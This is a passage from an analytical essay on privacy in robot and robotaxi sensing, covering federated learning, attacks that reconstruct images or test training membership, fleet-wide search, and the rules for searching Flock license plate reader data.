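The strength of that attack also matters. Xu and Ayday first tried to infer whether a home contained private objects from a summary of its exact map. This attack scored 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.444 scored by always giving the most common answer. An attack that used the full map scored 0.928. A company that tested only the weaker attack would have concluded that the map was safe.

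They also tried sending obstacles as plain boxes without labels. An attacker could infer the types of object from the sizes and positions of the boxes with a score of 0.704, compared with less than 0.002 for always guessing the most common type. Rounding the measurements to 10 centimetres lowered the score to 0.556 but made collision checking slightly less accurate. The attacker could still identify the type of room every time.

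One very effective change was to have a robot that is fetching an object tell the planner which area to drive to without naming the object. This cut the attacker's score for guessing the object from 1.000 to 0.077, and the robot reached its goal just as often. Household robots could adopt this now with little drawback, although the accompanying map would still reveal a good deal about the home.

These results come from simulated homes, and the attacker matched an altered copy of the same map rather than a new scan made weeks later. Furniture in real homes gets moved, which would make matching harder. But a real operator receives maps from the same home every day, and Xu and Ayday did not test what an attacker could learn by combining them.

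*Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation* proposes that cars send text descriptions instead of pictures. This improves privacy by removing faces. But a description such as "a man in a green coat leaves a clinic" is already searchable, so it may save the operator the work of indexing images.

### When the data has to leave

End-to-end encryption lets a company store recordings that it can't read, because only the owner's devices hold the keys. A warrant served on the company would produce only scrambled data, so police would have to go to the owner. This would have made a difference to the Ohio man whose footage Ring handed over from more than 20 cameras.

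Ring offers optional end-to-end encryption, but turning it on disables several features. Ring's servers can no longer detect people in the video, describe events or search recordings, and Search Party can't look for a dog in the footage. The owner also can't watch the video on Ring's website or let other account holders see it. A household robot could lose more, since a remote operator or a cloud model would need the images to help it.

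Encryption doesn't hide that the machine is sending data. Gong and colleagues include research on identifying a robot's actions from its encrypted traffic. Encryption also doesn't protect the nanny from the employer, who holds the keys.

Attested cloud processing is for machines that need a large model in the cloud. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It works roughly like this:

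1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and records a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the software, in a public log.
2. Before sending anything, the phone asks the server for a signed statement of the software it is running. A chip in the server signs it.
3. The phone checks that the fingerprint is in the public log, and encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.
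4. The server answers and deletes the data. The software gives Apple's own staff no way to log in and look.

Outside researchers can download the published software and check whether it deletes the data, which is a much better basis for trust than a sentence in a privacy policy. A robot maker could use the same design for difficult requests, such as recognizing an unfamiliar object, without keeping the pictures.

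The check confirms which software is running, but not whether that software is good for the people in the pictures. If a company openly published a version that searched every image for wanted faces, the phone or robot would accept it. The method also depends on the chip keeping secret the key it uses to sign the statement. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract these keys from servers with Intel and AMD chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest cloud company would have.

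### Searching a fleet without collecting its video

The designs so far limit what a company gathers in one place. A fleet operator may not need to gather anything to run a search. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis keeps a 30-day index of its own video, which takes up about 1.1 GB per car. The operator turns "man in a green coat near the clinic" into an embedding $q$ and sends it to every car. Each car compares it with its own index $D_i$ and returns the times and places that match. Together the replies are

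$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\{v\in D_i:\cos(q,v)\ge\tau\}=\{v\in D_1\cup\dots\cup D_n:\cos(q,v)\ge\tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the similarity that counts as a match. The right-hand side is what the operator would get by searching one central index of the whole fleet. Splitting up the storage therefore changes nothing about the answer, apart from cars that happen to be offline.

Such a search also requires little data transfer or computation. The query is about 1 KB per car, or 1 MB for the fleet. Each car compares it with about a million embeddings, which takes less than a second on a modern chip. At the error rate assumed earlier, the fleet would return about 11,000 matches for the month. If each match contained only a time and a place, all of them together would take up less space than one phone photo.

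Deleting all video immediately wouldn't prevent such a search, because the operator could tell the cars to report every match from now on. A fleet of robots could do more than cars because, as *Robots as AI Double Agents* (Shome, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) points out, robots are active and deliberate, unlike typical sensors. Someone who controls a household robot could send it into the garage to check for a particular bicycle.

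On-device storage still has advantages. An intruder who copies the company's servers finds no archive, and each car can keep its own record of the queries it received. On-device storage can also put data beyond the reach of a court order. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History from its servers to people's phones, after which it could no longer answer geofence warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. That worked because Google had no way to query the phones. A fleet operator owns its cars and can usually send them instructions, so it may still be able to search the data they hold.

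One protection is a fixed list of permitted queries. A car might report blocked roads, potholes and near misses with wheelchairs, and reject all other queries. For many purposes it could return only totals, such as the number of near misses in a district per week. The list has to exclude free-text and image queries. Even one permitted query that accepts any embedding would defeat the restriction, because an embedding can describe anything.

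### Updates and data that comes back

A software update could replace that list overnight. Feng and colleagues describe updates, cloud training and telemetry as the links between a fleet and its shared models, so an operator can't simply turn them off. Most makers already sign their updates so that a machine rejects software from anyone else. But signing doesn't help if the maker decides to add a search function, or if a government orders it to.

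American law hasn't settled whether a court can give such an order. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on it. A company that has already built a fleet-wide search would be in a weaker position to fight an order, because the court would only be asking it to use a tool it has.

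Publishing updates would help more than signing alone. A robot could refuse any version whose fingerprint is missing from a public log, much as Apple's phones refuse to send data to servers whose software isn't logged. Researchers could then notice a new search function soon after its release, but they couldn't stop it, and someone would have to read each version, which is tedious. Attackers may also learn from a published update which flaw it repairs before every owner has installed it.

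A physical shutter that a person closes by hand doesn't depend on software. Guests can see that the camera is covered, and no software update can open the shutter. *Deep Optical Coding Design in Computational Imaging* mentions a wearable camera whose shutter closes when software detects a private situation, but that software needs images of the situation first. A robotaxi can't cover its cameras while driving, so shutters mostly suit household robots that are idle for much of the day.

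Even when the machines do their daily processing on board, companies still collect data from them to train models. Developers particularly want recordings of moments when a model was unsure. If each of the 1,000 cars uploads ten 10-second clips an hour, the company receives less than 3 percent of the video, but over ten-hour days that is still about 280 hours of video a day. One way to reduce these uploads is federated learning, in which the machines send changes to the model instead of recordings.

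Safety investigators also need evidence. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) finds that privacy in vehicle perception currently depends mainly on keeping raw sensor data on the device, and says privacy methods must still allow safety audits. But Gong and colleagues warn that logging everything a robot perceives and does would create a serious privacy risk.

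Gong and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments as part of the answer. The robot keeps its detailed log and sends out only a fingerprint of it, $h = H(\text{log})$, which can be as short as 32 bytes. After an accident, investigators obtain the log from the robot, recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with $h$. If they match, nobody has altered the log since the robot sent $h$. The method can't show that the log was accurate to begin with, and Gong and colleagues say nobody has yet combined it with other techniques into a complete system.

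### China's rules for cars

Under China's trial provisions on automotive data security, which took effect in October 2021, companies should process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is really necessary. Cars should collect no personal data unless the driver chooses otherwise, and their cameras and radar should be no more precise than their function requires.

The provisions also cover bystanders, who can't consent to being recorded by a passing car. A company that has to record them for driving safety must anonymize the data before sending it out of the vehicle, for example by deleting pictures that identify people or obscuring their faces. Video of the car's surroundings that contains faces or number plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and can send abroad only after a government security assessment.

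Regulated companies have at least had to show some results. In April 2024, China's car industry association announced that 76 models from six makers, including Tesla and BYD, had met four requirements, among them anonymizing faces outside the car and processing cabin data inside it. These measures have the same technical limits as the blurring and on-board processing described earlier, but the law requires them, so they don't depend on each maker's goodwill.

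The rules restrict companies far more than they restrict the state. China's Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when police or security agencies request data for national security or criminal investigations. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that more than 200 manufacturers were sending the locations of electric cars and dozens of other measurements to government-backed monitoring centres. Blurring passers-by in a car's video does not stop the car from sending its owner's location to the authorities.

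## Does keeping data or training in separate hands limit surveillance?

Even a robot that processes its images on board may upload some so its maker can train a better model. With federated learning, each robot keeps its recordings, trains a copy of the shared model on them and sends back only the changes to the model. The word "federated" also describes a way of storing data, in which recordings stay with many separate owners, such as households or police departments, who decide what to share. A company can adopt either arrangement without the other, and only federated storage affects who may look at a recording.

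### Training one model without pooling the video

The basic method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to some of the robots.
2. Each robot trains its copy on its own recordings.
3. Each robot sends back the difference between its new copy and the one it received, along with the number of recordings it used.
4. The server averages these differences, gives more weight to robots with more data, and adds the result to the model.

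In symbols, the new model is

$$w^{t} = w^{t-1} + \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta w_i^{t},$$

where $w^t$ is the model after round $t$, $\Delta w_i^t$ is the change from robot $i$, $n_i$ is its number of recordings, and $\eta$ sets how large a step the server takes. Suppose three households have 100, 300 and 600 recordings, and their robots would change one number in the model by 0.4, 0 and −0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the server changes it by $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = -0.02$. The household with the most recordings has the most influence.

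*FedVLN* (Zhou and Wang, 2022) reports an early test of federated training for household robots, in which each of 61 houses kept its own data. Simulated robots followed written directions through realistic scans of houses and succeeded if they stopped within three metres of the goal. In unfamiliar houses, one model succeeded 47.5 percent of the time with federated training and 44.5 percent with central training. For a stronger model, the figures were 53.4 and 53.6 percent.

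Zhou and Wang also let robots practise in a new house before the test. The stronger model then succeeded 65.3 percent of the time when the houses pooled their data, 69.5 percent when they shared only updates to the part that processes language, and 68.9 percent when they shared nothing. The most private option was therefore almost as good as the best one for adapting a robot to a particular home.

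The privacy evidence in that study is weak. Zhou and Wang scored each method from 0 to 3 by what data left the house, where 0 meant raw data and 3 meant none. They did not test whether anyone could recover private information from the updates.

In *FedVLA*, Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested federated learning on robot arms rather than navigation. Each of the four clients, the separate holders of data in federated learning, had one task. On a real arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles, the model succeeded 63.3 percent of the time after federated training and 63.4 percent after central training. In simulation, the figures were 63.3 and 65.0 percent. These differences mean little, because chance alone would typically shift a comparison of 300 trials each by about four points.

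Plain averaging did worse, at 53.3 percent on the real arm and 51.7 percent in simulation. Miao and colleagues improved on it by giving more weight to clients whose models relied on similar internal components. They treated the data as private because it stayed with each client, but did not measure what the updates revealed.

### Where federated training falls behind

Researchers have since tested larger models. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divided 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark, among eight clients. *ForgeVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten clients with three tasks each. *Co-VLA* (Li, Er and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for a real robot arm across four clients with one task each.

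| Experiment | Federated success | Central success |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5 model | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Duan and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 model | 91.0% | 96.75% |
| Duan and colleagues, SmolVLA model | 75.25% | 90.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, tasks with different goals | 55.2% | 75.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, tasks with different objects | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Li and colleagues, real arm | 99.4% | 96.9% |

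Federated training works best when the model is already good and the clients' data is similar. On the tasks with different goals, Zhou and colleagues' method succeeded 2 percent of the time when each client had a single task and 95.4 percent when each had all ten. Real households would probably fall in between, since most robots would do several chores, many of them the same from home to home.

The result from Li and colleagues is weaker evidence for federated training than it looks, because their federated method processed four times as many training examples per step as the central one, and they tested only one type of robot arm. When Duan and colleagues trained on real arms at different sites, central training still performed better, apparently because the arms were calibrated differently. A company with thousands of slightly different robots would face the same problem.

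Sending model updates can also take more bandwidth than sending video. A full update to π0.5 is 7.24 GB, so a hundred rounds would total 724 GB per robot, the same amount of data as 40 days of video from the single robotaxi camera in the earlier example. Duan and colleagues cut the update to 0.24 GB by training only a small add-on to the model, and π0.5 succeeded just as often. For the much smaller SmolVLA, the same method lowered the success rate from 75.25 to 55.25 percent.

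Training also needs powerful hardware. Li and colleagues gave each client in the real-arm experiment an H100, a data-centre chip far more powerful than those in household robots.

### Hiding one household in a total

An update can reveal something about the recordings used to compute it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and *RoboFL* (2026), another federated method for robots, makes no formal privacy guarantee for the same reason. One protection is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the total of all the updates without seeing any single household's.

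Suppose households A, B and C want to change one number in the model by 4, −1 and 6. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B pick 70, A and C pick 25, and B and C pick 40. They then send the server

$$\begin{aligned}
A&:\quad 4 + 70 - 25 = 49\\
B&:\quad -1 - 70 + 40 = -31\\
C&:\quad 6 + 25 - 40 = -9.
\end{aligned}$$

The server adds these and gets 9, the same as $4 - 1 + 6$, because every random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a real system, the random numbers come from such a large range that the server could learn nothing about A from 49. For a weighted average, each household multiplies its change by its number of recordings before adding the masks. If a household loses its connection halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so practical systems include a way to remove them.

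The masks don't protect A if the server's operator also controls B and C, because it then knows their changes and can subtract them from the total of 9 to find A's. A robot maker usually runs the server and writes the robots' software, so it could add fake participants unless someone outside the company can check that the participants are real.

### What differential privacy costs

The total can still give away an unusual household. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that the result depends very little on any one record. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

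$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular recording was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, studying the model could raise that to at most 52 percent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and to at most 73 percent if $\varepsilon$ is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, it could rise to 99.97 percent, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

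A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model worse. In a common version of the method, halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise. The model gets less worse in a large fleet because the same total noise is spread over more households. Its effect on an average over 1,000 households is a hundredth of its effect on an average over ten.

Experiments in related fields show that stricter privacy settings can make training less effective. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) trained models to locate people's joints in pictures, and accuracy rose as $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.2 to 0.8, which weakens the privacy guarantee. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed a better way to learn privately from recorded demonstrations, but under strict privacy settings too little usable data remained for the method to help.

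The trade-off is harder for robots because their movement data can be the most sensitive and the least tolerant of noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G*, point out that movements may reveal someone's health, but that errors of a few millimetres can make a robot drop things. They therefore added the most noise to the language part of the model and less to the movement part, and also used secure aggregation. Their simulated robots succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, 22.2 points more than with plain averaging.

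Liu and colleagues' privacy guarantee applies to each recorded demonstration separately. It protects a person much less, because it weakens with every recording in which they appear. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for one recording, it can reach 10 for someone who appears in 20, and a nanny could appear in hundreds. To protect the nanny, the developer would have to treat all of a household's recordings as a single record, which requires considerably more noise.

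### Can anyone rebuild the pictures?

In a reconstruction attack, someone who sees a robot's update tries to work out which images produced it. The first attacks worked on small models and single images. Researchers have since extended them to large batches, many rounds of training and language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

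The danger may be smaller in practice than those demonstrations suggest. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested modern vision models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable", even from an update based on one image. Three object detectors resisted the attack under normal training, but one became vulnerable when clients used a different training mode. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they strengthened the existing attack before testing it.

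Their conclusion assumes that the server follows the rules and that the attacker has no model of what the private images are likely to look like. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) relaxed both assumptions to some extent by letting the server choose the model's design and use an image generator trained on similar pictures. They attacked a kind of small add-on that saves bandwidth and had been expected to leak less. Their rebuilt images had about ten times less squared error than those from an earlier attack on a set of tiny pictures (an improvement of 10.14 decibels), and about six times less on a set of faces (7.83 decibels). Most of these tests used one image at a time, while a robot's update normally combines many.

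A robot maker chooses the model's design, so the assumptions of Badiya and colleagues are plausible. But a maker that wanted the pictures could send out a software update that uploads them. Federated learning is therefore more useful against people who later get hold of the model updates, such as a thief, a curious employee or a court, than against a dishonest maker.

Attacks that reconstruct pictures from training updates also don't carry over directly to every kind of robot training. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error, an attack can produce a sequence of events that matches the update but could not have happened in the real world.

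Regulators have had to decide while the evidence is unsettled. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model updates might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues report that the authority has since become more favourable to such methods, provided the risks are properly assessed.

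### Was this recording in the training data?

The finished model can leak information too. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular robot demonstration was in the training data. They trained models on half of the demonstrations in each dataset, then compared 100 demonstrations used in training with 100 that were not.

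The attack's success score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training demonstration above one from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5. On the OpenVLA model, the attack reached about 0.999 using only the movements the model produced. The same signals were much weaker on another model, π0-fast, averaging about 0.61 and 0.72, but an attacker who also knew the correct movements reached 0.97.

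The defences that Peng and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Without a defence, the attack scored about 0.92 on single steps from OpenVLA demonstrations. The best compromise lowered this score to 0.72 and reduced the robot's success rate from around 70 percent to 67.2 percent.

These models were trained centrally on small datasets, and a model trained on millions of homes might reveal less. But federated learning by itself wouldn't prevent such an attack, because the attack works on the finished model. The attacker must also already have the images from the demonstration, which makes this a poor way to spy on a stranger's home. A customer who kept a copy of a robot's recording might use the same test to check whether a company had trained on it without permission.

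### The recordings are still there

Federated learning removes the need to upload recordings for training, but a remote operator still needs to see through the robot's camera, and investigators still need video of a crash. It also doesn't limit who may search the recordings that exist.

It may even give companies a reason to store more video on each machine. Zhou and colleagues designed their method to learn from logs that working robots could keep, which currently go largely unused. Their software labels the logs on the robot, so contractors wouldn't have to look at them, which would help prevent leaks like the one from the Roomba tests. But if a robot keeps a month of video for training, someone could also search that video. As in the earlier example of 1,000 robotaxis, an operator could do this without a central archive by sending a query to every machine.

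In a robotaxi fleet, the same company owns the server and all the cars, so federated learning spreads the data over many places but leaves it all under that company's control.

### When many owners hold the recordings

Federated storage can, in principle, limit who searches surveillance data. Flock Safety's customers, for example, own their license plate data, and each decides whom to share it with. But separate ownership did little to limit searches once broad sharing was easy to switch on. 4,734 agencies searched the cameras of one small Oregon town, and federal agencies got data in Washington State in three ways, including some that the local police had not knowingly allowed.

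Owning data is different from controlling the system that stores it. In August 2025, Flock's chief executive, Langley, acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that the company had run pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, without creating distinct permissions for federal users. A police chief could therefore own every record and still have no setting designed to keep federal users out. Customers depended on Flock to change this, and Langley said the company would put federal users in a separate category and no longer add them to statewide or nationwide searches.

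Local ownership would be more meaningful if sharing stayed off until the owner turned it on, since many owners never change the default. Owners should also be able to search the network without sharing their own data, which Flock's National Lookup does not allow.

Owners should also approve each request separately. Outside agencies and local officers searched Woodburn's network of 23 cameras about 11,000 times a day in 2025. Considering each search for one minute would have taken 23 people working eight hours a day. Searches on that scale are possible only because nobody has to approve them, so separate approval would force agencies to ask far less often.

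A request should name a place and a time, and go only to the owners of cameras there, with no standing permission to search the whole network. The drawback is that police who don't know which way a driver fled may not know whom to ask. An exception for urgent cases could cover some of these searches, but it would need clear limits to keep it from becoming routine.

Finally, each owner should hold a separate encryption key, so that police can't bypass the owner by serving a warrant on the company that stores the video. But an owner who loses the key could also lose the video.

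### Might one company refuse more often?

A good argument against spreading recordings among many owners is that a large company is better able to resist police requests. It has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it sees enough requests to notice when police ask for too much. In the *Chatrie* case, police narrowed their request for location data because Google insisted. A homeowner who gets a message from a detective has none of these advantages and may feel awkward about saying no.

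Numbers make refusal harder as well. Suppose police ask 40 households on a street for video, and each has only a 10 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 98.5\%.$$

If one clip is all the police need, they will almost certainly get it. A single company that refused would give them nothing.

But separate ownership is much better at preventing a complete record. Even if each household had a 90 percent chance of agreeing to share its recordings, the chance that all 40 would agree is only about 1.5 percent, while a company that agreed could hand over recordings of the whole street. Following someone through a city takes many recordings, so separate ownership protects people better against tracking than against a request for one clip.

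The protection from keeping data in separate hands depends on the owners deciding independently. Flock's customers used the same software, saw the same sharing options and had the same incentive to choose the widest one, so thousands of them made much the same choice. A company can also change its decision for everybody at once, as Ring did when it brought back police requests.

For household robots, it is probably best to leave the recordings and the key with the household, and have the maker provide legal help when police ask for them. A robotaxi company has no separate owners to hold the key, but it could share control with an independent trustee. Each car would encrypt its stored video with a key $k = a \oplus b$, where $a$ and $b$ are random-looking bit strings that reveal nothing about $k$ separately. The company would keep $a$ and the trustee would keep $b$, so neither could open the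 video alone. This would work only if the cars encrypted the video before anyone at the company could copy it, and if the trustee was willing to withhold $b$.

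## Which rules on searching work, and how can they be enforced?

A trustee who holds half of a key has to decide when to use it, and a company or police department that keeps searchable recordings has to decide when to search them. Access governance means the rules and technical controls that determine who may search data, for what reason and under whose review. Most of the evidence on how such rules work comes from license plate readers, because police have used them for years under written policies. In August 2026, about a week after The Washington Post reported on officers who had tracked people they knew, Flock Safety tightened several of its rules.

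### What Flock changed

Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced four changes to searching on 13 August:

| Control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 30 days by default | 7 days by default |
| Case code | Optional | Required for every police search, except in emergencies |
| Software that flags abnormal searches | Optional | Required for every police customer |
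| Searches by outside agencies | Each customer chose whom to share with | Each customer can also choose which offenses outsiders may search for |

Rankin and Lauer report that customers have until 1 January 2027 to adopt the compulsory measures. The 11 November version of Langley's announcement still gives the end of the year as the deadline for case codes and the detection software, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

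The shorter retention period is only a recommendation for existing customers, who keep their old one. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* confirms that the new default applies to new police customers. There is little public evidence yet of how many existing customers have adopted it. In Virginia, James City County cut its period from 21 days to 14, but Williamsburg Independent's *James City cuts Flock data retention period* (2026) reports that police in the area still keep data for more than seven days.

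Critics disagreed about the value of the changes. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) called the retention cut a possible "step in the right direction" but said most of the other changes repeated measures that had already failed. The Institute for Justice (2026) dismissed the package as "window dressing". Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told Rankin and Lauer that the changes were "better than the opposite", but he also wanted judges to check access.

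### What a seven-day limit stops

If cameras add records at a steady rate, the size of the archive is proportional to the retention period. Going from 30 days to seven shrinks it by

$$1-\frac{7}{30}\approx 77\%.$$

If every customer switched, the archive would fall from about 20 billion records to fewer than 5 billion. If customers accounting for a fifth of the scans switched, it would shrink by only 15 percent. An agency can also keep data longer, for up to a year, with approval from an elected official or governing body, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

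A seven-day limit on keeping records prevents anyone, including a thief or a rogue officer, from looking up where a car was three weeks ago. It also hides habits. If someone drives to a clinic every Tuesday, a 30-day archive shows at least four visits and a seven-day archive shows one, which could have been for any reason.

The limit does not prevent a search for yesterday's movements, so an officer who looks up a former partner every week can build a long history by saving each result. The limit also has no effect on hot-list alerts.

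Some investigations will lose evidence. If a victim reported an assault after two weeks, for example, the records would already be gone. Langley wrote that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week, but that figure excludes searches for a known plate, which are the ones that reconstruct a particular person's movements and may well go further back.

Flock's answer is Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve records for an active case. The effect on privacy depends on which records it preserves. A detective looking for a white van may get hundreds of results, and nearly all of those vans will belong to people unconnected to the case. The ACLU fears that Evidence Mode could preserve all of those results, or even all the data that the search covered. It would be safer if detectives had to select each record to preserve and the preservation ended when the case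 closed.

The ACLU would prefer a 48-hour limit. A compromise would let officers search the most recent 48 hours of records under ordinary rules, require a warrant for anything older, and delete records after 30 days. That would help victims who report late, but the older records could still be stolen.

### Reasons, case numbers and offenses

A reviewer can't judge a search if the only reason given is "inv". In the log of Woodburn, Oregon, about 22 percent of the reasons had three characters or fewer. According to the Woodburn Police Department, 56,886 were a single character, such as a full stop. Some short entries are real police codes, so these figures don't measure misuse. But an officer in Oregon can't be expected to know what "107" means in another state.

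Some of the vagueness was deliberate. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* reports that an intelligence center in the Houston area gave officers that advice after activists began publishing search logs.

Flock has tried before to improve the reasons officers give for searches. In 2025 it introduced a filter that blocked certain words, such as those connected with abortion in states that protect it. The ACLU says officers soon found that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock Safety (2026) told Californian police in February that every search since December 2025 had required officers to choose an offense from a menu. The menu makes the log easier to read, but an officer can still choose a false offense, such as "stolen vehicle".

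The new limits by offense have the same weakness, since they depend on the searcher's own description of the case. A city can now let outside agencies search its cameras for violent crimes and missing people while blocking immigration searches. That would have stopped the Florida wildlife officers who openly gave "immigration" as their reason, and it helps honest officers, who can't know the laws of every state they search. But it wouldn't affect an immigration hot list that the city's own police had switched on.

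A case number could be much harder to fake, provided that the software checks it. Langley's announcement mentions no such check. A good one would use the department's own records to confirm that:

- the case exists and is still open
- the officer is working on it
- the offense in the file matches the one chosen from the menu
- the file mentions the plate or the type of vehicle.

A stalker would then have to put false information into a real case file, where a colleague, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer might see it. The check would be awkward to apply in the first minutes after a crime, before anyone has opened a file. Flock allows officers to bypass the case code in an emergency and flags each of these searches for review. A department that bypasses the code in a third of its searches probably has a different problem from one that does so twice a month.

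### Approval by a colleague or a judge

Prior approval by a supervisor would take little time in a small department. Woodburn's own officers made about 2,500 searches in 36 weeks, or roughly 70 a week. At a minute each, a sergeant could approve a week's searches in an hour and ten minutes. But colleagues might approve each other's requests without checking them. A chief also has no superior inside the department, so a city manager or prosecutor should approve the chief's searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that in some towns the police chief reviews the logs, and that some chiefs have been fired or charged over misuse.

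The Institute for Justice wants judges to decide whether police can search. Its lawyer Michael Soyfer pointed out that the word "warrant" appears nowhere in Flock's reforms. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) also argues that police should need a warrant to search past records of a specific vehicle. EFF analyzed millions of searches and found that agencies that didn't need a warrant had searched well beyond specific investigations.

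Judges could not approve a warrant for every search at the present rate. If a national network runs 150,000 searches a week and each application takes a judge ten minutes, the work would occupy 625 judges full time. A warrant rule, like a rule requiring each camera owner's approval, would force police to search much less often, which is what its supporters want. Chuck Wexler, who directs a police research group, told Rankin and Lauer that the right balance was more likely to come from department policy than from company changes.

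The level of approval a search needs could depend on how much it reveals. An alert for a stolen car needs no approval because it requires no archive. A supervisor could approve a search of one street for the half hour around a robbery. Following one car for several days should require a warrant, whether or not the courts eventually decide that the Constitution demands one. In an emergency, officers could search first and justify the search to a judge within 48 hours.

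### What audit logs have caught

An audit log records who searched what, when and for what stated reason. It can't stop a search, but it has exposed more misuse than any other control. Individual cities' logs revealed the immigration searches described earlier. In July 2026 the Savannah Police Department in Georgia found suspicious entries in its log, partly with Flock's detection software, and fired four officers and two civilian employees. Some had looked up friends and relatives, and one officer had let another agency use the system.

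Another audit in Georgia led to the arrest of a district attorney's investigator on charges that include stalking. According to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former Ogeechee Circuit District Attorney's Office Investigator* (2026), the investigator had left a sheriff's office but still had access to its Flock account. Closing the account on the employee's last day would have been a simpler protection than an audit.

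An audit can also lead a city to give up its cameras. In three years of routine checks, Chandler, Arizona, found its first search that it could not explain as ordinary police work. The city announced in *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) that it was ending use of its 40 cameras.

### What disappeared from the logs

Flock's customers have two main logs, one of searches by the department's own officers and another, the network log, of searches of its cameras by outsiders. On 11 December 2025 the network log lost officers' names and license plates, according to a police reply quoted in van Pelt's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes logs and campaigns against the company. The site's *Florence, KY Oct 2025–Jan 2026* shows that the Kentucky city's log contained more than 60,000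 different plates in full weeks before the change and never more than 19 afterwards.

Flock had a good reason to hide the plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that several departments had released logs without removing the plates, which exposed active investigations and millions of people's plate numbers. A list of everyone the police have looked up is also sensitive in itself. But Flock also removed the plates from the logs that police departments receive, so a town can no longer see from its network log that one outside officer has searched for the same plate 600 times.

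Flock could protect the plates and still show the pattern by replacing each one with a keyed fingerprint,

$$t = F_k(\text{plate}),$$

where $F$ is a scrambling function and $k$ is a secret key held by an outside auditor. The same plate always produces the same $t$, so repeated searches stand out. The key is essential. There are only $36^7 \approx 78$ billion possible plates of seven letters and digits, and without a key someone could run them all through the function on an ordinary gaming computer and see which one matched. The same method would give each officer a constant code name. If the log showed officer 5512 searching for the same plate every night, the town could ask the auditor to find out who it was.

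A log also has to be complete. Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* reports that entries can go missing and that downloads of the same log can differ. The website is hardly neutral, but a customer should be able to check this without relying on either side. One way is to chain the entries:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the newest entry, $h_{i-1}$ covers everything before it, and $H$ computes the same kind of fingerprint as for a robot's log. If Flock gave each customer the latest fingerprint every evening, it couldn't later delete or change an entry without producing a different one. Chaining can't reveal a search that the system never recorded. Van Pelt says that Flock doesn't log searches that its filter blocks. It should, because an officer who tries three different reasons for the same plate deserves a closer look.

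### Who has time to read them?

Van Pelt estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* that a town in the national network would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. Other records suggest this figure is reasonable. Florence's log contains 137,000 to 259,000 searches a week over eight full weeks, and Woodburn's averaged about 77,000 a week. EFF obtained data on more than 12 million searches over roughly ten months, or over 250,000 a week if none were counted twice.

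At one minute per search, reviewing 150,000 would take

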